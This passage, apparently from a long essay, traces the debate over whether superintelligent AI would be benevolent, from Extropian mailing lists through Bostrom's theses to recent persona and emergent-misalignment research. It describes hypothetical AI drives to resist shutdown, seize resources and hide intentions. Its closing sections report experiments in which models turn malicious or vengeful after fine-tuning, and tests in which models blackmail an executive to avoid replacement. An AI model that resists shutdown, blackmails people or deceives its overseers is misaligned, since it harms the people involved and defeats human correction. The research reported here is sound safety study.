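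In the same paper, Bostrom gave a limited role to Yudkowsky's idea of leaving moral questions to the machine. To the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, he argued, a superintelligence could do it better than people. They could ask it to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had better memories and had thought about it for a very long time. But its designers would still have to choose its original motives. Like Yudkowsky with his Gandhi example, Bostrom argued that an agent won't willingly give up its top goal. He allowed that this might not apply to humans, whose drives compete and who may have no top goal. The argument therefore applies better to a paperclip maximiser than to a human like Loosemore, with his temper.

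Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, asked what else a machine with an arbitrary goal would want. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defines a drive as a tendency that will be present in an advanced AI unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, uses the example of a robot that only wants to play chess:

- A better algorithm will help it win for ever after, so it wants to improve itself.
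- A change that slightly altered its goal would do lasting damage, so it studies itself closely, writes its goal down clearly and guards it.
- It wants its preferences to be consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend all their money travelling in circles.
- It can't play chess once someone has unplugged it, so it tries to stop them.
- More space, time, matter and energy mean more chess, and it has no particular concern for who gets hurt while it collects them.

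Omohundro said a chess-playing robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He didn't think barriers to self-modification would help. If programmers gave the robot a revulsion to changing its own code, it could build a second program to make the changes.

Chess programs have beaten the best humans for decades, and none has resisted being turned off. They search only through moves on a board, and protecting the power switch isn't one of those moves. Omohundro's robot is different because he defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions in the world seem most likely to achieve its goal. His conclusions apply to AIs as far as they fit that definition.

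Loosemore and Omohundro both imagined an AI examining its own design. Loosemore expected it to see its motives as optional, whereas Omohundro expected it to copy them and keep the copies secure. If the AI already wants something when it begins examining its design, Atkins's question supports Omohundro's view.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Bostrom (2012) put all this into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. One, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

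The thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. It doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely, or that a superintelligence will probably have a strange one. Bostrom did think it would be easier to build a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one with humanlike values, but that is a separate claim about engineering. It also doesn't imply that designers can easily give a machine the goal they intend, or that nobody can predict what the machine will do. An emulation, for example, might keep the motives of the person it was copied from. The thesis is compatible with there being a moral truth.

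Philosophers who believe in moral truth can object that a superintelligence would learn it, and that nobody can sincerely believe an act is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated not to do it. David Hume held that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire. If he was right, the objection fails. Bostrom didn't want to rely on Hume, so he offered three other replies. A strong enough desire might outweigh any motivation that came from the moral beliefs. High intelligence might not bring those beliefs. Or a system might plan extremely well without having anything that works like a human belief or desire.

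Others would say that some goals are irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Bostrom took no position on whether this was irrational. The man could still be brilliant at planning for his goals, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays, and the thesis is about that kind of ability.

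The hardest case for the thesis is a moral fact that nobody could fully understand without acting on it. Bostrom replied that a mind might be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand such facts. This saves the thesis but leaves room for an objection. In 2003 he had included "general wisdom" among the things that a superintelligence does far better than people, so a critic could say that a machine that can't understand moral facts isn't wise, and therefore isn't superintelligent. That would be a fair use of the word, but the machine could still outwit people. If such facts exist, though, a mind with the missing faculty would be much safer, and it would be well worth finding out how to build one.

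Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is about means. It holds that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. In notation, a means *m* is convergent if

*P*(*g* | *m*, *s*) > *P*(*g* | not *m*, *s*)

for a wide range of goals *g* and situations *s*, where *P* is the chance of achieving the goal. Bostrom's examples were survival, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal can lead to the last of these. An AI that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could finish them and then build more and more equipment to check that there really were 32, if it had nothing better to do and the checking cost it nothing that it cared about.

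The thesis doesn't attribute a survival instinct to machines. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people file tax returns, but nobody says they have a drive to do so. A program might let its hardware be destroyed if a copy elsewhere would keep pursuing the same goal.

He also listed exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or because storing part of its goal took too many resources. Omohundro credited Shulman with a similar case, in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge and lets everyone see it, to deter them. An agent might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate. Loosemore's AI would be an example if somebody had given it that wish to begin with.

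More intelligence isn't always worth having either. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a good rock, then attaches itself and digests part of its own brain. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it efficiently, or for one that arrives after others have claimed everything. Bostrom said that nobody yet fully understood how powerful rivals would alter these incentives, which leaves open the possibility of Hanson's world of many AIs.

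Together, the two theses are a good answer to the claim that every superintelligence would be moral. They are much less useful for predicting what a particular superintelligence will want, because that depends on how people make it. They are also a reason to be cautious about good behaviour that serves some other goal. A machine calculating pi might cooperate with people for years because that gets it more digits. Bostrom wrote that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it ever expected to get more digits by destroying people.

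### Would a sentient AI care about sentient life?

Ilya Sutskever suggested that care could arise from how minds model one another. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, when he left and started the company Safe Superintelligence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies should aim for an AI that robustly cares about sentient life. He thought this might be easier to build than one that cares about human life alone, "because the AI itself will be sentient". He believes people feel some empathy for animals because we model others with the same circuit we use to model ourselves, which is the most efficient way to do it.

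Sutskever's argument is better than an appeal to intelligence in general, because it names a mechanism that an engineer could look for. It depends on the AI being sentient, which he asserted without argument. Like Wyrick's proposal about mirror neurons, it also needs a further step from modelling a feeling to caring about it.

Sutskever's other remarks make that step look harder. Later in the interview he said that evolution had "baked in" our social desires, such as the wish to be in good standing, and that he knew of no good explanation of how it did this. He had considered whether evolution makes the brain care about whatever happens at a fixed location in the cortex, but rejected the idea because children who have lost half their brains still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. He was talking about social standing, not empathy, but if evolution had to build in the desire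 for standing, it may have had to build in empathy too.

Sutskever said that care for sentient life "needs to be achieved", not that it would come by itself, and that people might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful system pursued even this goal single-mindedly. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, trillions and then quadrillions of them. With eight billion people and a quadrillion sentient AIs, a machine that cared equally about every sentient being would give humanity less than a hundred-thousandth of its concern. Sutskever agreed that caring for sentient life might not be the best criterion, but he thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider, and he wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems.

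## Who changed their minds, and why did opinion shift?

Sutskever assumed that an AI won't start to care about others by itself. Yudkowsky denied this in 1998 but came to accept it over the next four or five years. His September 2008 essays on *Overcoming Bias* describe how he changed his mind. In them he calls his younger selves "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001" and harshly criticizes both.

### Yudkowsky's reversal

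From 1996 to 2000 Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence of any kind, as soon as possible. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008) he lists the methods he would have accepted, including evolved programs and ad hoc rules, and says he would have preferred a Manhattan Project that tried them all at once. He had loved technology since childhood, and he assumed that no step towards superintelligence could be dangerous.

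His main defence of the plan was the argument he gave the Extropians in 1998, that a world without real value can be ignored when deciding what to do. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, from the same series, finds several faults in this argument. He had pictured value as a substance that a meaningless world would lack, so that every outcome there would be worth zero. But if every outcome were worth 100, there would also be no reason to prefer one to another, so zero was not special. He had also assumed, without ever writing it down, that "should" means whatever makes a mind act, so any mind that worked out what it should do would do it. His trust in superintelligence depended on this assumption.

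In 2001, Yudkowsky added Friendly AI to his plans as insurance against "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". Having a backup plan made it easier for him to admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later 20%. He now thinks it also let him avoid stopping to rethink everything. He dropped his plan for an open-source project, but he still meant to start coding as soon as the Singularity Institute had the money.

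*My Naturalistic Awakening* describes what finally changed Yudkowsky's mind. In 2002 he was writing about how natural selection had produced human intelligence, and he thought of the two as opposites. A reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that his planned AI looked a lot like a human mind. Yudkowsky answered that engineers probably couldn't build a completely alien mind, because they wouldn't understand it. Then he tried to write a science fiction story about a physical effect that forces an outcome by constraining the events leading up to it. The effect wasn't a mind and hadn't evolved, but it had something in common with both minds and evolution. He used the term "optimization process" for anything that narrows the future to a small part of what is possible.

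The word "goal" had misled him because it suggests someone who wants things. Such a person might reconsider, or realise that the programmers had meant something else, but nobody expects that of the effect in his story. He began to see a mind as a model that predicts what each action would lead to, combined with a utility function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes. It takes the action *a* for which

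the sum of *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*) over all outcomes *o*

is highest. Here *P* is the model's prediction and *U* is the score. A more intelligent machine has a better *P* and searches through more actions, but neither improvement changes *U*. This is the argument that Yudkowsky credits. Looking back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, by turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

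This is close to Bostrom's later orthogonality thesis, and it likewise leaves open how likely a fatal goal is. Yudkowsky goes further in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, saying that the target is very small compared with the space a designer has to search. He compares people who hope to hit it without knowing how with a lottery player who asks how you can be sure they won't win. The comparison works if developers choose *U* more or less blindly. If they have some way of aiming, their accuracy matters more than the target's size.

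The same essay describes a change of attitude that may have mattered as much as the argument. Yudkowsky had accepted the danger in theory without feeling that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had been comparing his project with its rivals, and now realized that even the best project, with excellent reasons to go ahead, could still kill everyone. His new rule was to do nothing until he positively knew it was safe. An AI researcher who follows such a rule has to admit to not being ready to write code, and so loses standing and probably funding.

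Yudkowsky wrote these recollections about six years later, and he says that he can't stand reading his old writing and that people who were there have already corrected him once. He dates the change to late 2002, while the LessWrong Wiki puts it in 2003. It had certainly happened by 29 December 2004, when he mentioned his old mistake about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences in a post to SL4 and said he was planning to stop the solar system from being turned into paperclips. In the same post he blames the mistake on years of arguing with his parents and other people, who kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and he says that arguing against it led him to the opposite error about machines.

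After 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superintelligence, as long as it was Friendly. In December 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he called Friendly AI technically difficult and complained that Hanson had misunderstood it as a plan for "a God to rule over us all". He has since given up his plan to build a Friendly superintelligence.

### People who moved less

Bostrom had less to retract, because he had never expected a machine to be kind unless somebody made it so. He warned of a malicious AI in 1996, and in 1998 he wanted protective values built into machines. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes a 2002 passage in which he calls superintelligence one of the technologies "especially worth promoting", because it could reduce many other threats, although it has dangers of its own. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*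 dwells much more on the dangers.

Hanson has moved even less. In 1996 he expected law and deterrence to restrain AIs, and in 2008 he expected no single AI to get far ahead. His published debate with Yudkowsky includes a second, live round from 2011 and two later posts by Hanson. In a 2023 essay for the magazine *Quillette*, he still thought most fears of AI were overblown.

Goertzel is the most interesting of the optimists because he was trying to build a general AI and had been the Singularity Institute's director of research. In October 2010 he published a long reply to what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". In the copy on IEET's site, he defines this as the claim that if he or anyone else working on advanced AI succeeded, they would be highly likely to cause "an involuntary end to the human race". He had no personal quarrel with the institute, which he said had been good to him.

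A passage quoted on LessWrong from Goertzel's essay (2010) reconstructs the argument behind the idea:

1. Somebody builds an advanced AI without a design that is provably Friendly.
2. It probably has a hard takeoff.
3. The result is probably a superhuman mind of one of the many kinds that don't fit human values, which are complex and fragile.
4. Such a mind won't make people happy or keep them around.

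He thought this made sense "if you accept the premises", but he didn't accept them. He argued that developers wouldn't pick a mind at random, and he expected them to have time to learn from early, weaker systems. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe in the real world. He did agree that advanced AI carried significant risks, and elsewhere he proposed an "AGI Nanny", a powerful AI that would look after humanity while people developed other dangerous technologies.

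Goertzel's answer to the third step resembles Lorrey's second argument from 2000, that programmers would start near the human mind. But Goertzel no longer expected AI to inherit kindness from humans. He thought people could teach it kindness and would have time to check the result, a claim about engineering and the speed of takeoff. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began comparing their views by listing points of agreement, including that technology had already put humanity on a risky course.

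The AI and nanotechnology writer J. Storrs Hall kept the older and bolder hope. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, he argues that people have become better because they have become smarter. He expects machines to continue the trend and reach a "hyperhuman" morality, without our animal heritage to hold them back. Like other inferences from clever humans to clever machines, his relies on evidence from people who already had some sympathy.

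Other optimists accepted the main objection and looked for a way round it. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Lincoln Cannon (2010) responded to a talk by Joshua Fox, who had argued that superintelligence doesn't imply benevolence. Fox reasoned that people may be unable to punish or reward a superintelligence, and that neither simple nor complex goals have to include kindness. Cannon called the talk insightful, but in his title he asked a different question, whether a superintelligence without benevolence could last.

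### The reunion of January 2026

More, Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky debated online on 9 January 2026. The account published in Mindplex is by a writer who places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp" and often doesn't say which speaker held a view.

Yudkowsky held that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project because today's language models are black boxes. He wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. If the bombing started a conventional war and humanity survived, he would count that as a success.

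More answered that everyone is already dying of old age, and that advanced AI could help prevent it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued about the same trade-off in 1998, over whether to wait a year. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. If AI would end all death the day it arrived, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points to be worth it for people alive now. More's argument is strong if waiting would teach us almost nothing about safety, but much weaker if a year of research would help even a little or if future generations count.

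Other speakers preferred many layers of imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for a method that works the first time. Some thought that today's models would help build a transparent successor, or that people should enhance their own brains to keep up with AI. Vita-More said that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." The writer took comfort from this, concluding that some misalignment is normal and even useful. But More and Yudkowsky can safely disagree partly because neither could destroy the other.

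According to this account, nobody argued that AI would be kind because evolved beings had made it or because it was clever. The only old arguments the account mentions are those about trade and merger. It also warns that AIs will free themselves if people treat them as slaves, which assumes they would feel resentment. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought they would not.

### Was there a consensus to lose?

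Members of the Extropians list never agreed that AI would be kind. Bostrom, Clemmensen and den Otter all thought it might wipe people out, and they argued this in the same threads as the optimists. Those who worried about AI weren't united later either. In his 2010 essay, Goertzel named Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil as knowledgeable people who rejected the Scary Idea. Readers on LessWrong questioned whether he was right about Bostrom, who had urged caution for years, and pointed out that someone can urge caution without thinking disaster is likely.

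The view that got the most attention did change. In the late 1990s, a newcomer would have met both views on the same mailing list. By 2015, one who looked up superintelligence would mostly have found warnings. Four things could explain this, and more than one may be true.

### Better arguments

The timing fits poorly with the idea that good arguments caused the shift. If they did, people should have changed their minds when they heard them, including people who had reasons not to. Yudkowsky heard the main objections from Bostrom and Fabulich in December 1998 and rejected them. He changed his mind four years later because of a story he was writing.

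There is better evidence that people conceded against their own interests. Yudkowsky gave up a plan he had promoted for six years. Goertzel, who wanted to build a general AI, granted that it was risky. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, began as a doubter. In a 2011 conversation with the donor Jaan Tallinn (transcript in GiveWell, 2011), he expected a team of humans and computers to outdo humans in any field before a computer could do so alone. He thought this was true even of the study of intelligence, which made a sudden takeoff by one machine less likely. The next year he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. By 2016 he had publicly changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and the foundation he led, Open Philanthropy, later became one of the institute's main funders.

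Philosophers still haven't settled the underlying question. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that since even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable and morally defensible, a superintelligence surely could too. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, replies that it might well have this ability and know which goal is morally right, but that in most situations its existing goal would give it no reason to change that goal. Atkins made the same objection to Loosemore twenty years earlier, and it still looks right.

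### People leaving

A group's average opinion can shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose six members of a ten-person mailing list put the chance of disaster at 10% and the other four put it at 60%. The average is 30%. If four of the optimists lose interest and leave, the average rises to 43%.

Opinion may have shifted partly because newcomers heard less from the optimists, even though prominent optimists remained active. More, Vita-More and Goertzel are all still active, and the Extropy Institute's mailing list continued after the institute closed in 2006. Those who left were mostly people worried about AI. They followed Yudkowsky to SL4, then to *Overcoming Bias* and *LessWrong*, where new readers came to learn about the subject. Optimists who stayed on the old list could go on posting without many newcomers noticing.

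To test this properly, someone would have to classify what a few dozen regulars said about AI each year and track who changed their minds, who left and who arrived. The public archive has enough posts for such a study, but without one, the evidence is limited to the careers of a handful of people.

### Money and institutions

Donors' money doesn't explain the first and most important change of mind, which was Yudkowsky's. Brian and Sabine Atkins funded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up AI, and Yudkowsky turned against that aim while they were funding him. From 2006 the institute held its Singularity Summits with support from the investor Peter Thiel, and invited optimists such as Goertzel and Kurzweil to speak. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley, and Tallinn told Karnofsky that it seemed to have enough money for what it was doing.

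Donations to the institute grew in 2014 and 2015, and Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.1 million for it in 2019 and another $7.7 million in 2020. By then such donors were also paying for courses, fellowships and research posts elsewhere. Funding like this affects how many people spend their careers on an argument, and who they meet while working on it.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this process in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They looked at web forums and career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and concluded that the community recruits people and produces knowledge in ways that reinforce each other. A student might read the community's forum, win a prize that its members judge, and get a grant from one of its donors. This would very likely influence what the student believed. But the same is true of most academic fields,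 so the finding is a reason to look for evidence from outside the network, not a refutation of what people inside it think.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, go much further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, beginning with transhumanism and extropianism and ending with effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the movements drive the race to build general AI. They group those who fear superintelligence with those who welcome it, because both expect it to decide humanity's future.

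Gebru and Torres are right about the shared origins, as the Extropians archive confirms. Their history also shows that donors didn't simply favour people who were worried about AI. Thiel supported the Singularity Institute and was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, and investors have since put far more money into building AI than philanthropists have put into warning about it. But grouping the two sides together hides their disagreement. Yudkowsky and More come from the same mailing list and want opposite things, and tracing their origins can't settle which of them is right. Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of the history, that engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and should build systems with a defined purpose instead. That is quite close to Yudkowsky's complaint about black boxes.

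### Bostrom's book and the laboratories

Many AI researchers gave the subject little thought before *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. In January 2013 the philosopher Huw Price wrote in *The New York Times* that the possible dangers of a singularity deserved study. Dechter replied in *Is AI scary?* (2013), on a Princeton machine learning group's blog, that after months of toiling on an AI algorithm he was "not remotely worried". The institute, by then called MIRI, wasn't making much effort to persuade such people. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker who appears to be Yudkowsky says that MIRI was gathering a community to do research, not to influence others.

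The book reached a different audience. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter within weeks, and the following January he gave $10 million for AI safety research, much of which went to university researchers. This fits the explanation well, though Musk was already interested in AI.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had argued with Yudkowsky, had earlier brought the worry to at least one leading laboratory. In September 2008, Legg commented on an essay in which Yudkowsky described his own folly. Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also thought that a group that waited for a solution was unlikely to build AI first, in which case its work would probably have no effect. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a separate module, so work on it was already work on AI. Shulman added that it can be rational to take fewer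 precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but that people apply this reasoning in a biased way.

Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, acting on his own argument that worried people should be among those who build AI. When Google bought the company for $400 million in January 2014, the founders made Google promise to set up an AI ethics board, according to the *Superintelligence FAQ*. This was six months before Bostrom's book came out, so the book probably did more to make the subject respectable than to bring it into the laboratories.

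### Not kind by default, or probably fatal?

In March 2016 Yudkowsky asked Caplan which step of the case he denied. Caplan accepted that AIs are not "automatically nice". He also accepted instrumental convergence, including the idea that a paperclip maximiser would hide its intentions until it was nearly sure of winning. He rejected rapid takeoff, and he thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since people aren't automatically nice either. He said the conclusion would follow only if AIs had a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found this plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, which scared him no more than existing governments did.

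Caplan's comparison with people works only while nobody is much stronger than everyone else combined, and he relied on slow progress to keep that true of AIs. He also wrote that he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years, but paying passengers were riding in driverless taxis well before the ten years were up.

Yudkowsky also made a forecast in the comments that now looks questionable. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it continued for two years after an AI passed as human in a no-holds-barred, hour-long test of every ability that conversation can reveal. He would even be shocked if an AI passed that test before the world ended. Today's models can do much of what such a test would demand. Whether any of them would pass his strict version is arguable, but they have come closer, with less disaster, than he seems to have expected.

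Another commenter, mjgeddes, gave even odds to each of four steps in Yudkowsky's case and multiplied them, getting

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

This is valid only if the steps are independent. If either all of them held or none did, the answer would be 50%. So two people who agree on how likely each step is can still get answers that differ by a factor of eight. Yudkowsky had warned against a similar mistake on SL4 in 2004. His example was a coin that is probably biased towards heads, where doubt about the bias should not be counted again at every toss.

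Surveys of AI researchers find both a large minority who are seriously worried and a majority who expect things to go well. The largest is by Katja Grace and colleagues, who report it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In late 2023 they got answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those they contacted. Different groups of respondents gave the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" under three wordings:

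| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

The median in the last row is twice the median in the first, though it ought to be lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Respondents evidently didn't have precise numbers in mind, and the wording of the questions affected their answers. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. After reading a description of the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field.

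The 5% figure is older than the argument about Bostrom's book. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, and the median estimate of the chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 was 5%. The 2008 and 2023 groups were very different, so comparing them can't measure a trend, but it gives no sign that typical expert estimates rose as the risk got more attention. The 2023 answers predate three years of very fast progress, and opinion may have moved since.

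Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, an idea Omohundro and Bostrom had spread years before. Experts who knew least about such ideas tended to worry least. The arguments may persuade people who encounter them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to seek them out.

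## Does learning from human writing revive the argument?

The people on the Extropians and SL4 lists expected programmers to write an AI's mind line by line, breed it, or scan it from a brain. Hardly anyone foresaw that companies would train one on human writing. Lorrey came closest in September 2000, when he remarked in passing that a young AI would be strongly humanlike for a while because all its information would come from human civilisation. The next year, Yudkowsky acknowledged in a footnote that an AI might get the idea of hitting back from human literature. Today's leading models do learn first from human text, so they could acquire human motives without sharing our ancestry or being scanned from a brain.

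### From predicting people to playing one

In the first stage, *pretraining*, developers train a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, the network needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, think pretraining teaches a network to simulate a huge cast of characters, including real people, fictional people and the robots of science fiction.

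A pretrained network will continue a racist rant as readily as a recipe. In the second stage, *post-training*, developers use conversations between a user and an AI assistant to adjust the network until the assistant's replies are more like the ones they want. This may include character training, which aims at traits such as curiosity. Interconnects' *Character training* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude 3 was its first model to receive this training.

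Pretraining could pass on sympathy, vanity and spite, at least as patterns of behaviour that the network can reproduce. Post-training can strengthen some of these patterns and weaken others. It can also create habits that no human has had, because it rewards whatever scores well.

The human patterns form early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looks for directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Adding more of a direction makes the model show more of the trait. In the open model OLMo-3, these directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Post-training changed how strongly the model expressed the traits but didn't erase the directions. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly finds that a simple detector could read emotion from the internal activity of pretrained models as accurately as from that of post-trained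 ones.

Yudkowsky's rule that complex adaptations don't appear in source code by themselves still holds, because the patterns come from the writing of people who had the adaptations. But he expected that programmers would have to supply each adaptation deliberately. Anthropic wrote in *The persona selection model*, a shorter post on the same idea, that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it "even if we tried".

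An assistant trained on human writing isn't a copy of any particular person. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the characters a model can play by recording its internal activity while it plays them. According to Marks and colleagues, the assistant lies near helpful, professional human types on this map. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the assistant's values as inherited from fragments of many speakers, and warns that the resulting mix may include values nobody intended. An emulation of a kind nurse would have one person's virtues and faults in their usual proportions, but nobody has met a person with the assistant's combination of values.

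### How bad code produced a villain

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. After this training, the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Models trained this way have talked of harming humans and taking over the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in the original experiment's controls, training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material.

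Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and also produced it by training on bad advice about health, law and money. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Bad car advice and bank robbery go together, on Marks and colleagues' account, because the same sort of person would offer both. Training on an answer changes the network's estimate of what sort of character the assistant is. In the strictest version of this idea, the network updates as a detective would:

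*P*(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*y* | *x*, *h*) × *P*(*h*)

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the answer, *h* is a type of character, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose, to use invented figures, that the odds of the assistant being malicious start at 1 to 999, and that a malicious character is 50 times as likely as an honest one to slip a security hole into someone's code. One such answer raises the chance of malice from 0.1% to about 5%, a second raises it to 71%, and a third to 99%. If the user asked for insecure code, an honest character would write it too, so the chance stays at 0.1%. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong, but it explains why the teaching examples did no harm.

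Wang and colleagues also divided GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and searched for those that became more active after the bad training. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the malicious models behave better. Marks and colleagues report that the feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features in four open models back to web text. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and the documents that matched these features repeatedly contained stories about villains and domination.

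So the inheritance argument was partly right, but not in the way Lorrey hoped. Models did learn human character types from human writing, and a model that takes on one of a type's vices can take on the rest as well. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI without an evolved history would lack spite as well as kindness, but a model trained on writing about spite can produce it when prompted.

About 200 good examples were also enough to remove the effect after training on insecure code. When Wang and colleagues trained models on data written by people, instead of bad answers generated by a model, broad malice appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

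### The punched machine, 25 years later

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky listed five things an AI would have to work out before it returned a punch in the nose. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that learned to retaliate from short stories. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one human asks another for help. In 100 of them, the person asking suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper stays friendly but starts to give subtly harmful advice. They then had another AI play the user in ordinary conversations about new subjects, such as medicine and home safety. The model gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none of those in which the user stayed polite.

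People had already done the five steps of reasoning and written down the result. But before this training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in only 0.3% of conversations with a rude user. Human literature is full of revenge, but either learning from it hadn't made the model vengeful or post-training had suppressed the habit. Fewer than one story in fifty brought out the vengeful behavior.

In another experiment, the stories hinted only through body language that a helper disliked working on spreadsheets. The helper still gave good advice, but a model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks for itself. Models also picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled the assistant. They copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones, and people from Yale or Cambridge more than people from less famous universities.

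This weakens Yudkowsky's "detached lever" argument. A pretrained model copies examples of conduct, good or bad, even though no programmer wrote the machinery for it. It responds most strongly to examples set by characters like itself, a bit like the 13-year-olds who copy 17-year-olds in Byrnes's account of approval.

### Blackmail and science fiction

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports 2025 tests of 16 models from several companies. Each model played "Alex", an AI that read a fictional company's emails and could send its own. Alex learned that an executive called Kyle was about to shut down and replace it, and that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers wrote the story so that honest protest looked useless and Alex could reach nobody else in time.

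In one version, the model had instructions to serve American interests, which its replacement wouldn't share. In another it had no assigned goal, and the emails said that the replacement had exactly the same priorities and simply worked better. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model. These are the blackmail rates for six of the models:

| Model | Replacement with different goals | Replacement with the same goals |
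|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |

With no threat and no conflict over goals, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone.

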